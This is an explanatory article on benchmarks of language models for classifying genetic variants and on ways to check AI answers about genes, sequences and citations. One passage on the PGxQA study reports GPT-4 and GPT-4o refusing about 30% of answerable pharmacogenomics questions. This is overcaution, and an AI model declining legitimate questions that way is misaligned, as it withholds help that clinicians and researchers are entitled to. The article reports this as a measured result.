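The models were fairly good at judging whether a paper's evidence pointed towards a variant being pathogenic or benign. About 86% of GPT-4o's choices matched the experts' on this, compared with 52% for random choices. The models were much worse at choosing the exact criterion, where the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 42% of the time.

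In another task, models were given a criterion and had to decide whether the paper met it. The experts had judged the criterion met in 43% of the 242 test cases, while most models judged it met in about two thirds.

| Model | Accepted, when experts accepted | Rejected, when experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.9% | 42.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.4% | 49.2% |
| Llama 4 | 75.2% | 37.7% |
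| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| o4-mini | 57.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.5% | 51.4% |

GPT-4o wrongly accepted more than half of the criteria that the experts had rejected. Some of the criteria were for benign evidence, so these errors would overstate the evidence that a variant is harmful in some cases and that it is benign in others. Showing GPT-4o ten worked examples raised its F1 score only from 0.634 to 0.657, and more examples didn't raise it further.

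*VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* covers laboratory experiments on variants, the kind of evidence in the invented example above. It tested four models, the newest being Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When screening abstracts, the models found 87% to 90% of the papers that might contain such experiments. The best F1 score was 0.792, for Sonnet 4.5, which implies that roughly three in ten of the papers it selected were irrelevant. That is acceptable if a person reads the selected papers afterwards, but the 10% to 13% that the models missed are a bigger concern because nobody will go looking for them.

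Given the full paper, o4-mini reached an F1 score of 0.979 at distinguishing damaging results from harmless ones. All four models had difficulty grading the strength of the evidence. In the worked example, a mistake about strength alone changed a variant's classification from VUS to "likely pathogenic", so a tool could correctly identify every result as damaging or harmless and still misclassify many variants.

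People also find it difficult to judge experimental evidence. The 2015 standard gave little detail on how to do it, and laboratories applied the criterion in different ways. ClinGen tried to supply the missing detail in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (2020). In some cases where a model disagrees with the experts, another expert would probably disagree with them too.

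Murugan's results are better. Her team had five models look for 128 variants in 281 papers and count the patients who would qualify as evidence under PS4, the criterion for variants that are more common in patients than in other people. In 97.9% of papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 each correctly reported whether the variant was there. Their patient counts matched the experts' about 85–90% of the time. These results are unpublished. Only 13 of the papers did not contain the variant, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model finds a variant that isn't there. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in four of the 13.

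This is hard partly because papers can use different names for the same variant. In one of the team's examples, the variant p.Asp482His in the cholesterol gene LDLR appears in a 1998 paper as D461H, because the older numbering leaves out the first 21 amino acids, which the cell removes to make the finished protein. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the two names. o4-mini reported that the paper didn't mention the variant. Claude Sonnet 4 listed D461H as a possible name but still failed to find it in the paper.

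Another paper lists 14 people with bowel cancer and a particular variant in the gene MUTYH. The correct count for PS4 was zero, because the disease is recessive and none of the 14 met the rules for recessive conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 14, applied the rules and answered zero. It also flagged the case for expert review.

Murugan mostly used newer models than CGBench and gave them a narrower task. A separate step condensed the guidelines before the models read any papers, and the team revised its prompts after people had reviewed the output. Any of these differences could explain the better scores, so a laboratory that copied only the choice of model might not get the same scores.

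### Right labels with wrong reasons

A model can choose the correct criterion and justify it with the wrong result from the paper. Queen and colleagues checked for this by comparing a model's explanation with the experts' in cases where the model had chosen correctly. A second language model judged whether the two explanations cited the same evidence and drew the same conclusion from it.

| Model | Explanations that matched, no examples in the prompt | Explanations that matched, 30 examples |
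|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

When GPT-4o was given no examples, its explanation matched the experts' only about half the time, even when it chose the right criterion. These percentages are rough because the judging model had an F1 score of 0.744 against a human check and gave no credit for valid reasons the experts hadn't mentioned. Queen and colleagues suspect that some of GPT-4o's improvement came from imitating the style of the experts' explanations.

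The mismatch is still large enough to affect how people use these tools. A laboratory that scores a tool only on its final classes will count a correct class with a wrong explanation as a success. Human reviewers read the explanation, and a reviewer who finds that it cites the wrong experiment has to start again. If later research discredits a study, the laboratory also needs to know which classifications relied on it, and it can't tell this from a wrong explanation.

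*VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) scored the class and the reasons separately from the start. It gave three models 100 variants with structured evidence, so the models did not have to search for any. The test covered only five criteria. The models handled population frequencies well but tended not to use the most influential criteria unless the evidence was unmistakable.

One of those criteria was PS1, which applies when a different DNA change that produces the same amino acid change is already an established cause of disease. It is strong evidence, worth four points. A variant with PM2, PP3 and PS1 has seven points and is likely pathogenic, but a model that overlooks PS1 will count only three points and classify it as uncertain. This error is the same size as the one caused by the invented study, which added four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both improved considerably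 when Basharat and colleagues pointed out the PS1 evidence.

### Overcalling and retreating to "uncertain"

A classification tool can err by calling a variant more harmful than the evidence supports, which geneticists call overcalling, or by answering "uncertain" when the evidence is good enough for a definite class. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The largest comparison that separates them tested AIVA, a system that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 8,387 variants that 35 ClinGen expert panels had classified. The table combines "likely pathogenic" with "pathogenic" and "likely benign" with "benign".

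| Expert panels' class | AIVA: pathogenic | AIVA: uncertain | AIVA: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic (3,518) | 3,113 | 404 | 1 |
| Uncertain (2,851) | 464 | 2,250 | 137 |
| Benign (2,018) | 18 | 540 | 1,460 |

AIVA agreed with the panels on about 81% of the variants. It almost never confused pathogenic and benign variants, calling one pathogenic variant benign and 18 benign variants pathogenic. Its most common error was calling benign variants uncertain, which it did for 27% of them. For a patient, that usually means needless worry and perhaps further tests.

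The 464 uncertain variants that AIVA called pathogenic, 16% of all the uncertain variants, are more serious errors because each could lead a doctor to treat a patient or test relatives on evidence that an expert panel found insufficient. Moving a variant from "uncertain" to "pathogenic" is not conservative, even though the two classes are neighbours. AIVA's developers nevertheless include this group when they describe its errors as mostly conservative shifts to a neighbouring class.

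AIVA had a higher overall F1 score, averaged across the classes, than two rule-based programs (80.5%, against 75.3% for BIAS-2015 and 60.6% for InterVar). But BIAS-2015 scored higher on variants from eight of the 35 panels. The gap was largest for TP53, a gene in which inherited variants cause many kinds of cancer. AIVA scored 48.0% on TP53 variants and BIAS-2015 scored 59.4%. Panels adapt the criteria to their own genes, and a general-purpose system may do worst where the adapted rules differ most from the standard ones. For a laboratory that tests one gene, the result for that gene is more useful than the average.

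The 81% may also be too high. The expert panels publish their classifications in ClinVar, so a model could have been trained on them or found them online, then repeated them without weighing any evidence. A fairer test would use variants that the panels classified after the model's training ended, and would block access to the panels' entries.

The wording of a request may also encourage overcalling. Laner advises laboratory staff to assume that a variant is harmless and see whether the evidence overturns that assumption, because people want to find something and tend to ignore evidence that doesn't fit. A user who asks a chatbot "could this variant explain my symptoms?" starts from the opposite assumption. None of these benchmarks measured the effect of wording, but it would be easy to test by asking about the same variant in both ways.

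### Drug-response genes

The 28 criteria don't apply to inherited variants that cause no disease but change how a person responds to a medicine. The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) publishes separate guidelines that link combinations of these variants to a drug and a dose. Laboratories name each known version of the relevant gene with a star and a number, such as CYP2C9*9, and a person's two versions together determine how quickly the body processes the drug.

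Keat, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *PGxQA*, generated most of their 110,207 questions from CPIC's database and gave a selection to five models from 2024. GPT-4o was the best overall. These are its results on the steps from a gene version to a prescription:

| Question | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| How does this gene version affect the gene's function? | 47.7% |
| How does a person with these two versions process drugs? | 43.5% |
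| Should this patient avoid the drug, change the dose or take it as usual? | 56.4% |

The last question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was much better at naming the genes that a doctor should test before prescribing a drug. It named 94% of the correct genes, but only 60% of the genes it listed were correct. That 60% rose to 81% when the question came from a "researcher" instead of a "clinician", even though the reference answers were largely the same.

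Keat and colleagues also asked questions that had no answer, for example about invented genes. GPT-4 and GPT-4o declined to answer about 70% of these, but also about 30% of the questions that did have an answer. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined fewer than 20% of either kind.

Four experts then rated answers to 15 questions, most of them real questions from doctors and researchers. The experts did not know which answers came from GPT-4o. On a five-point safety scale, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.08 and the human answers 4.85. Despite that average, some of GPT-4o's answers were dangerous, including wrong advice for a liver transplant patient on tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection. Such a case is easy to get wrong because the new liver carries the donor's genes.

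Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. The lookup steps also suit a database connection, as Keat and colleagues recommend, because CPIC's tables already contain the answers. A transplant patient's question would still require judgement, because the tables don't record whether the patient's own liver or a donor's is processing the drug.

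### Reopening unsolved cases

The best evidence that language models can help with this work comes from patients whom experts had failed to diagnose. About half of people with rare diseases have no clear genetic diagnosis even after extensive testing. Researchers keep linking new genes to diseases, so an old file may contain an answer that nobody could have recognised at the time, but specialists rarely have time to recheck these files.

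OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study of 376 such cases by researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI, published in the journal NEJM AI. For each case, the team gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model a list of symptoms and a table of the patient's filtered variants, usually with data from both parents. The model proposed the most likely genetic explanation and gave its evidence.

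At least two team members then reviewed each proposal under the ACMG/AMP criteria. A proposal became a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team returned the result to the family.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 |
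| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, meaning someone outside the research team had already made the diagnosis but it was missing from the file. The other 11 were new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries are still a useful test because the model reached the same answer as an outside expert without seeing it in the file.

A yield of 4.8% is respectable for cases that several teams had already examined, and OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of such cases also report single-digit gains. One of the patients first showed muscle weakness at age nine and learned the cause, a variant in the gene HSPB8, about a week before her 28th birthday.

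In another case, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. It suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. No single criterion would have identified it, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the connection.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the model found more than a fresh human review would have. Reviewers could see the model's confidence scores, which may have influenced their judgments. In earlier tests on solved cases, those scores averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, but they were a reasonable guide to which proposals to read first.

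The study also did not measure how much time experts spent on the review, or how much of that time went to false leads. If the model proposed an explanation in every case, reviewers had up to 358 proposals that did not lead to a confirmed diagnosis. At 80 minutes each, those would take about 477 hours to review, or roughly 27 hours for each of the 18 diagnoses. The actual time could be much lower, since a specialist can reject a poor proposal in minutes. A hospital considering the same approach would need that figure because its experts have little time to spare.

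## Checking an answer before it is used

Software can check many of the facts in an AI tool's answer about a gene or variant before a specialist evaluates the reasoning. Most of these checks take seconds, but each covers only one aspect of an answer, and a false answer can pass several of them.

### Gene names

The easiest check is to look up the gene's symbol on HGNC's website. Each gene has a page with its approved symbol, full name, chromosome location, aliases and former symbols, as Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) describe in *The importance of being the HGNC*. An invented symbol has no page, and an outdated one leads to its replacement. For example, MARCH1, which Excel turned into a date, is now MARCHF1, and FRAP1 is now MTOR.

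The page also gives an HGNC ID, which is safer to compare than the symbol because it stays the same when the symbol changes. Curators replace it only when they substantially redefine the gene, for example by splitting it in two.

Some gene symbols have referred to more than one gene. In the mouse, Arg1 is the official symbol for the enzyme arginase 1, but *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* notes that it is also an old name for the gene Tinagl1, once called "androgen-regulated gene 1". A model could take a finding about Tinagl1 from an old paper and attach it to arginase, and the symbol in its answer would still be valid. In 2005, *Thesaurus-based disambiguation of gene symbols* counted 4.9% of human gene symbols as ambiguous, affecting 17.5% of genes. Those figures are old, but papers that use the old names are still in use. Comparing the full name and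 chromosome as well as the symbol can reveal the error.

A wrong answer can also be a valid symbol for a different gene, since *Genenames.org* lists more than 43,000 approved symbols. In *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms. For one patient, GPT-4 apparently supported MYH4 by citing an association with deafness that belongs to MYH14. HGNC lists both genes, so looking up the symbol would not reveal the mistake.

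GPT-4 described a "TOR3A syndrome". TOR3A is a real gene, but researchers found no mention of such a syndrome in the literature. The model had probably based the description on TOR1A, which is linked to a movement disorder. To catch errors like this, someone has to check whether the gene is linked to the disease, for example in OMIM.

### Variant descriptions

A program can check whether a variant description follows the HGVS format without using any DNA sequence. But a correctly formatted description can still be false, and the program can detect this only by fetching the reference sequence and testing whether the description fits it.

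The free web tool VariantValidator (Freeman, Hart and colleagues, 2017) compares the reference base stated in a variant description with the reference sequence and reports any mismatch. In their example, the base at position 48,275,363 on chromosome 17 is C in GRCh37, so NC_000017.10:g.48275363C>A is a valid description. NC_000017.10:g.48275363G>A has the same format but is invalid because it gives the reference base as G.

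Mutalyzer, an older tool, can do this too, but the user has to choose the right part of it. In 2017 its Position Converter accepted the false description and translated it into a transcript position, which made the error harder to see. Lefter, Vis and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Mutalyzer 2* that the converter doesn't compare descriptions with the sequence, and advise users to run its output through Mutalyzer's Name Checker. The Name Checker also tests whether the position lies within the sequence, whether a range runs in the right direction, and whether a position in an intron (a stretch that cells cut out of the RNA) is counted from a real boundary.

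People need these tools as much as AI models do. Over five years, about half of the descriptions that users gave Mutalyzer were correct, and 41% contained an error. (Users may be more likely to check descriptions they already doubt.)

The sequence check is weak for a single-letter change because the reference will have the stated letter at an invented position about one time in four by chance. A GRCh37 position mislabeled as GRCh38 passes about as often. If a deletion is written with its three deleted letters, the probability of a chance match falls to about one in 64, but a deletion written without its letters cannot fail this check. If the answer includes an rsID, comparing the position with the dbSNP record is a much stronger test.

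VariantValidator also converts a variant description between genome builds and lists its equivalents in other transcripts. For example, the MCL1 variant NM_182763.2:c.688+403C>T is in an intron in that transcript, but in two other transcripts of the gene it lies in an exon, a part that cells keep in the finished RNA. An AI answer that dismissed the variant for being in an intron would therefore depend on which transcript the tool used.

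Users can check a position by converting it to the other genome build and back. If the result differs from the original, the two builds don't match neatly in that region, and someone should examine it by hand. If the result is the same, the conversion worked, but the position may still be wrong, because a position with the wrong build label can also convert back to its original value. Even specialists mislabel builds. Freeman and colleagues' paper labels a position on NC_000001.11 as GRCh37, although elsewhere it correctly treats that sequence as GRCh38.

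When a user enters a position that doesn't fit an intron boundary, VariantValidator suggests the most probable valid description. This helps if someone miscounted. But if a model invented the variant, the correction replaces an obvious mistake with one that is harder to notice, so a user who gets a correction should go back to the source of the answer.

Writers also have to carry the result of a check into the final text. University of Manchester's *Study reveals worrying extent of imprecise gene and gene mutation naming* reports naming errors in all 52 Genetics in Medicine submissions that researchers examined. Peter Freeman, the study's senior author, reports in Clinical Chemistry's *Universal presence of gene/variant nomenclature errors in journal manuscript submissions* (2026) that half gave no reference sequence and 41% gave no genome build. The journal had required authors to run their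 variants through VariantValidator and send in the output, so they had the correct names but still left the errors in their manuscripts.

A laboratory that builds such a check into its software should test it with false descriptions as well as true ones. *VarSim*, which describes a new tool for this purpose, reports that all 750 coding descriptions in its benchmark passed the sequence check. This result is a good sign that the tool accepts valid descriptions, but it doesn't show how many false ones the tool would reject.

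### Sequences and primers

The program BLAST searches a database for stretches of DNA or protein similar to a given sequence. It can show whether a sequence from an AI tool belongs to the gene given in the tool's answer. Park and colleagues' software used BLAST in this way to flag wrong sequences in cancer papers.

A match means more for a longer sequence, because an invented one is less likely to match by chance. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 20-letter sequences, and the human genome has about six billion places where one could start, counting both strands. If the genome were random, an invented 20-letter sequence would have roughly a 0.5% chance of matching exactly somewhere, while a 12-letter sequence would match in about 360 places. Real DNA is full of repeats and near-copies of genes, so a user should look at all the close matches, not just the top one. A control that is supposed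 to match no human gene should have no close matches.

Primers need a further check because they work in pairs. PCR (the polymerase chain reaction) copies the DNA between two primers, which must bind to opposite strands and point towards each other. If the far end of the target reads GATTACA, the second primer has to be the reverse complement, TGTAATC, which is the same stretch read backwards with each letter swapped for its partner. (Real primers are longer, usually about 20 letters.) If a model gives GATTACA instead, BLAST will find a perfect match in the right gene, but the two primers will point the same way and the reaction won't copy the target.

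A simulated PCR catches this mistake. The program looks for places where the two primers face each other at a reasonable distance, then reports the length and location of each product, including any from a second gene. It is less useful for predicting how the real reaction will go, because primers can stick to each other or bind poorly at the chosen temperature. The laboratory has to run the reaction to find out whether this happens.

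### Citations

Anyone checking a citation for a claim about a variant should confirm that the paper exists, that it discusses this variant, and that its findings support the claim. Models often cite papers that don't exist. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes this error and another, in which a model credits a finding to the wrong paper. Searching a literature database for the title will expose an invented paper.

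A variant is harder to find in a paper that doesn't use its standard name. In *Multinational proficiency tests for EGFR exon 20 insertions*, laboratories described one mutation in the cancer gene EGFR in more than six ways. VariantValidator lists equivalent descriptions to search for, but the list won't include every outdated name.

SourceCheckup, from Stanford University, is the best-known system for measuring whether sources support medical answers. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of the cited sources supports each statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early version of the study, with five models and 1,200 questions. For four of the five models, a significant share of the web addresses they gave did not work.

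The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, didn't have that problem, but its sources still failed to support about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For questions based on a public internet forum, its sources fully supported only 30% of answers. This is worrying because patients' questions are probably more like the forum questions than ones from a medical textbook.

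In one example, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. The link worked and the source was about defibrillators, so a quick check would probably have missed the problem. A claim about one genetic variant would be similarly unsupported if it cited a paper on a neighbouring variant.

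These models are almost three years old, and the questions were about medicine in general. Newer models may cite more accurately. SourceCheckup also measures whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a false statement can pass and a true one can fail. For example, an AI tool could say that MYBPC3 G278E causes heart disease and cite the study that first reported this. The paper exists, names the variant and supports the claim, but the variant is benign. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the intended use, given its date, design and population. The control group in the G278E study would have been a reason for caution.

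### Software that checks its own claims

Checking every statement by hand is slow. For *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, four scientists reviewed 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about groups of genes. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found published evidence for every fact in it, and 354 (88%) met that standard. Of the rest, 15 gave a gene the wrong function and 34 were speculation. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, but the gene's known role is in forming fat tissue.

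*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work. GPT-4 takes a list of genes that may act together, proposes a name for their shared process and writes an explanation. The system splits this text into separate claims and uses the gene symbols in each claim to query 18 databases. GPT-4 then compares each claim with the records, marks it as supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises its answer.

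Wang and colleagues ran GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets, which produced 15,903 claims. The system classified 84% of the claims as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted. It gave no clear verdict on about 7%, and those claims are best treated as unchecked.

GeneAgent's checks improved the final answers modestly. On the largest collection of gene sets, the average similarity between its proposed name and the correct one was 0.705 (1 is a match), compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without the checks. GeneAgent named 15 of the 1,106 sets exactly, and GPT-4 alone named three.

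Human reviewers checked 132 of GeneAgent's verdicts and judged 92% correct. They judged only whether each verdict followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a verdict they judged correct could still be wrong about the gene if the system had consulted the wrong database. The sample also came from only ten gene sets, and GeneAgent had refuted 21% of the claims in it, compared with 8% overall.

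Wang and colleagues found two kinds of mistake among GeneAgent's worst results. Sometimes GeneAgent rejected a correct name for a biological process because its databases didn't cover that process, and sometimes it endorsed a wrong name after consulting a database that didn't fit the question. The first mistake is a particular risk for little-studied genes, since true claims about them may not be in any database yet.

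### Missing and added genes

One of the most useful checks requires no biology. When a user gives a model a list of genes to rank, every gene should come back exactly once. Kafkas and colleagues gave three models a patient's symptoms and a list of 5 to 100 genes, one of which was the known cause. They tried a short prompt and a detailed one with an example of the expected output. These are the results for one of their datasets:

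| Model | Prompt | Left out at least one gene | Added at least one gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Short | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Short | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Falcon 180B | Short | 44.0% | 6.8% |
| Falcon 180B | Detailed | 12.0% | 30.8% |

The detailed prompt told the models to include only the user's genes, but they added other genes more often when given it. The prompt reduced GPT-4's omissions on this dataset but increased them from about 15% to 25% on the other two. The output therefore still needs to be checked, even with a better prompt.

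A gene missing from the output may be the one causing the patient's condition. One test used ten genes per patient, so the causal gene should always have appeared in the top ten. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3.5's output omitted it for 18% of patients. A doctor working down such a list would never reach the right gene, and nothing in the output would show that it was missing.

Counting the genes catches many of these errors, but the count is still right if the model drops one gene and adds another. A short program can find omissions, additions and duplicates by comparing the model's list with the original item by item. This also works for lists of variants or patient samples. The comparison doesn't check whether the ranking is correct, and with 100 genes, GPT-4 ranked the true cause first for only 60% of the patients in this dataset.

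All three models are old, and current ones probably omit fewer genes. The comparison is so easy that there is little reason to skip it.

### Asking a second model

People often check an AI answer by asking another model, which works best if the two models make different mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on the same 100 multiple-choice questions in both English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 977 were correct.

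The 23 wrong answers fell on 12 questions. Five of those questions were answered wrongly more than once, with the same wrong answer each time. Five answers gave chromosome 22 as the smallest human chromosome. Chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest, which suggests that 22 is the smallest, but 21 is smaller.

The other question with five wrong answers was about a woman with a 50% prior chance of carrying the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle disease that mainly affects boys. She has three sons, all unaffected. The chance of this is one in eight if she is a carrier and almost 100% if she is not. The probability that she is a carrier is therefore (0.5 × 0.125) ÷ (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5), or about 11%. Running this calculation in a few lines of code would be a better check than asking another model.

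Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call the shared errors exploratory evidence, and the pattern is weaker than it first appears. Each model answered every question twice, once in each language. Three of the five questions had only two wrong answers each, so one model may have made the same mistake in both languages. The other two questions had five wrong answers each, so at least three models must have made the same error. The study can't show whether the cause was overlapping training data or a tempting wrong option.

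Comparing answers with a second model would have caught most of the errors. Grok 4 gave ten wrong answers and Gemini 3 Pro gave one, so they must have disagreed on at least nine of Grok 4's ten errors. Disagreement is a simple and useful warning that someone should look at the source. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially on subjects where many textbooks or websites repeat the same outdated statement. A laboratory estimating how many errors will remain shouldn't count two agreeing models as two independent checks.

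Asking the same model again is probably an even weaker check. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may be overconfident when checking its own output, so GeneAgent consults databases.

### Human reviewers

Most plans for using AI in medicine include a person who reviews the output, but what that person does varies a great deal. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread the answer, and challenged the model with more questions. Some checked the references, which gave them a sense of security. The SourceCheckup results suggest that this reassurance is justified only if the doctor reads the source and finds the claim in it.

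Intuition is little help in checking a chromosome position or an rsID, because even an expert wouldn't have memorized it. Experts also disagree with one another. In Stanford's study, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus on whether a source supported a statement more often than the doctors agreed among themselves.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A limited search found no trial that measured this for AI answers about genes or variants, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but there are good reasons to expect it. If a tool is as accurate as the five models were on their exam questions, a reviewer will see about one error in every 43 answers, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. The manuscript study also shows that people can leave an error in place even with the correction in front of them.

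Review is likely to work better when the reviewer has a specific task. The four scientists who checked GPT-4's sentences had to find evidence for every fact, which is slower than judging whether a paragraph sounds right but much harder to do without paying attention. For a variant, a laboratory could ask the reviewer to choose the ACMG/AMP criteria before seeing the model's choice, then explain any difference. This takes more expert time, so it makes sense for software to remove the invented symbols and mismatched positions first.

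### Laboratory confirmation

When a result will affect a patient's care, a laboratory can confirm the variant by a second method. A common choice is Sanger sequencing, which reads one short region of DNA at a time. If the first method misread a letter, the second is unlikely to make the same mistake. Testing a fresh sample can also reveal that someone swapped two patients' tubes.

A second test can confirm that the patient has the variant, but not that the variant causes the disease. The patients in Boston who received false reports about their heart disease presumably carried the variants named in those reports, so a second test would have confirmed the variants without correcting the reports.

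A negative result can be misleading too. If an AI tool gives a GRCh37 position and the laboratory designs its primers from GRCh38, the test will read the wrong stretch of DNA and find nothing unusual. A variant where a primer should bind can also cause a false negative, because the primer may copy only the person's other, normal copy of the gene, so the test misses the variant the laboratory is looking for. Comparing the position with the dbSNP record before ordering primers prevents the first problem, and repeating the test with primers that bind elsewhere can reveal the second.

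## Recording where an answer came from

Checks like these show whether an answer is right on the day someone runs the checks. If a colleague questions the answer a year later, the database may have changed, the company may have replaced the model, and the conversation may be gone. A provenance record stores which source, version, query and model produced an answer, so the colleague can work out what happened.

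### One complete record

Suppose a laboratory is drafting a patient's report and asks an AI tool how ClinVar classifies a variant in GENE1. The gene, the variant and the rest of this record are invented.

| Field | Entry | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | ClinVar class of c.412G>A in GENE1 | The tool looked up something else |
| Answer | Likely pathogenic | Somebody changed the wording later |
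| Time | 2 November 2026, 14:05 UTC | The answer was right then but is wrong now |
| Database and release | ClinVar, local copy of the 5 January 2026 release | The copy was out of date |
| Accession and version | VCV999999999.3 | The tool read the wrong record, or the record has changed since |
| Genome build and position | GRCh38, chromosome 7, 99,000,412 | The position came from another build |
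| Transcript | NM_999999.2 | The position was counted along another transcript |
| Exact query | NM_999999.2:c.412G>A, human only | The search was too broad or covered another species |
| Raw result | "Likely pathogenic", one submitter, criteria provided, March 2021 | The model copied the wrong field, or answered after an empty reply |
| Model and prompt | Model M, 15 September 2026 version; prompt 12 | The errors began with an update |
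| Approved by | R. Osei, 15:40 the same day; compared the answer with the raw result | Nobody checked, or the check covered too little |

In December a colleague looks up the variant and finds that ClinVar now lists it as having uncertain significance. With only the report and the current entry, the colleague can't tell whether the original answer was a mistake. The classification might have changed in late November, after the model answered correctly. Or the model might have misread the entry, looked up a different variant or answered from memory.

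The colleague can settle this from the record. The raw result matches the answer, so the model copied it correctly, and the transcript and position match the patient's variant. But the tool had searched a ten-month-old copy of ClinVar. ClinVar keeps earlier versions of updated entries, and the history shows that the submitter downgraded the variant in June, so the answer was already out of date when the tool gave it. Osei's review missed the change because it relied on the same copy.

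The laboratory can now replace the copy and search its records for every other answer that used it. It also knows that the model did not cause the error, so replacing the model would not help. The record should still include the model's version, because companies withdraw models, as OpenAI did with those behind GeneGPT. The approver's entry is most useful to a colleague or court reading it later if it includes what the approver checked.

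### How often classifications change

Variants change class as laboratories test more people and run more experiments. Ruscheinski, Reimler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Analyzing the Reclassification Dynamics of ClinVar Variants*, followed 1,496,916 variants through ClinVar's releases. Not counting moves between "likely" and definite classes, about 6% changed class, most of them only once. The share that will eventually change is probably higher, because many entries are recent. In 24 genes covered by a tumour test, the number of classified variants grew by 52% between March 2022 and March 2024, according to *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting*.

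Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023) studied 80 genes behind metabolic diseases that newborn screening covers, in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*. Between 2014 and 2020, the class or review status of 22% of the variants changed. Review status is ClinVar's star rating for how well supported a classification is. Most changes to pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants were towards stronger support, but about 8% of those variants moved towards weaker support.

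Individual laboratories seem to change their own conclusions less often. *Prevalence of variant reclassification following hereditary cancer genetic testing* covers 1.45 million people tested from 2006 to 2018. Only 0.7% of the variants first called pathogenic or likely pathogenic moved to a different clinical category. ClinVar's combined class can also change when a second laboratory disagrees with the first, which probably explains part of the difference.

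Reclassification affects more patients than the rate per variant suggests. In the same cancer data, 7.7% of distinct VUSs were later reclassified, but these made up 24.9% of all VUSs in patients' reports because many patients shared them. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures. The testing led to 59,955 amended reports, about one for every 28 original tests.

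Complete reversals between pathogenic and benign are rare. A scientist at the testing company Invitae told The Scientist, for *Genetic Variant Classification*, that they made up about 0.06% of the company's reclassifications and that nine in ten variants of uncertain significance (VUSs) had not changed. Invitae was comparing its classifications with its own later ones, so the figures show that they are stable but not necessarily correct. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* reports that reversals under the company's classification system fell from 0.45% in an early version to 0.011% in a later one, though the newer classifications have probably had less time to be overturned.

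New rules can also change a variant's class without new evidence about it. When experts applied rules written for the eye-disease gene RS1, 21 of 47 variants already in ClinVar changed class, according to *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*. Most of the changes were small, and only three variants moved from "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign" to "uncertain".

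Updated variant classifications don't always reach the patient. *Imprecision medicine* found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in patients' health records were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

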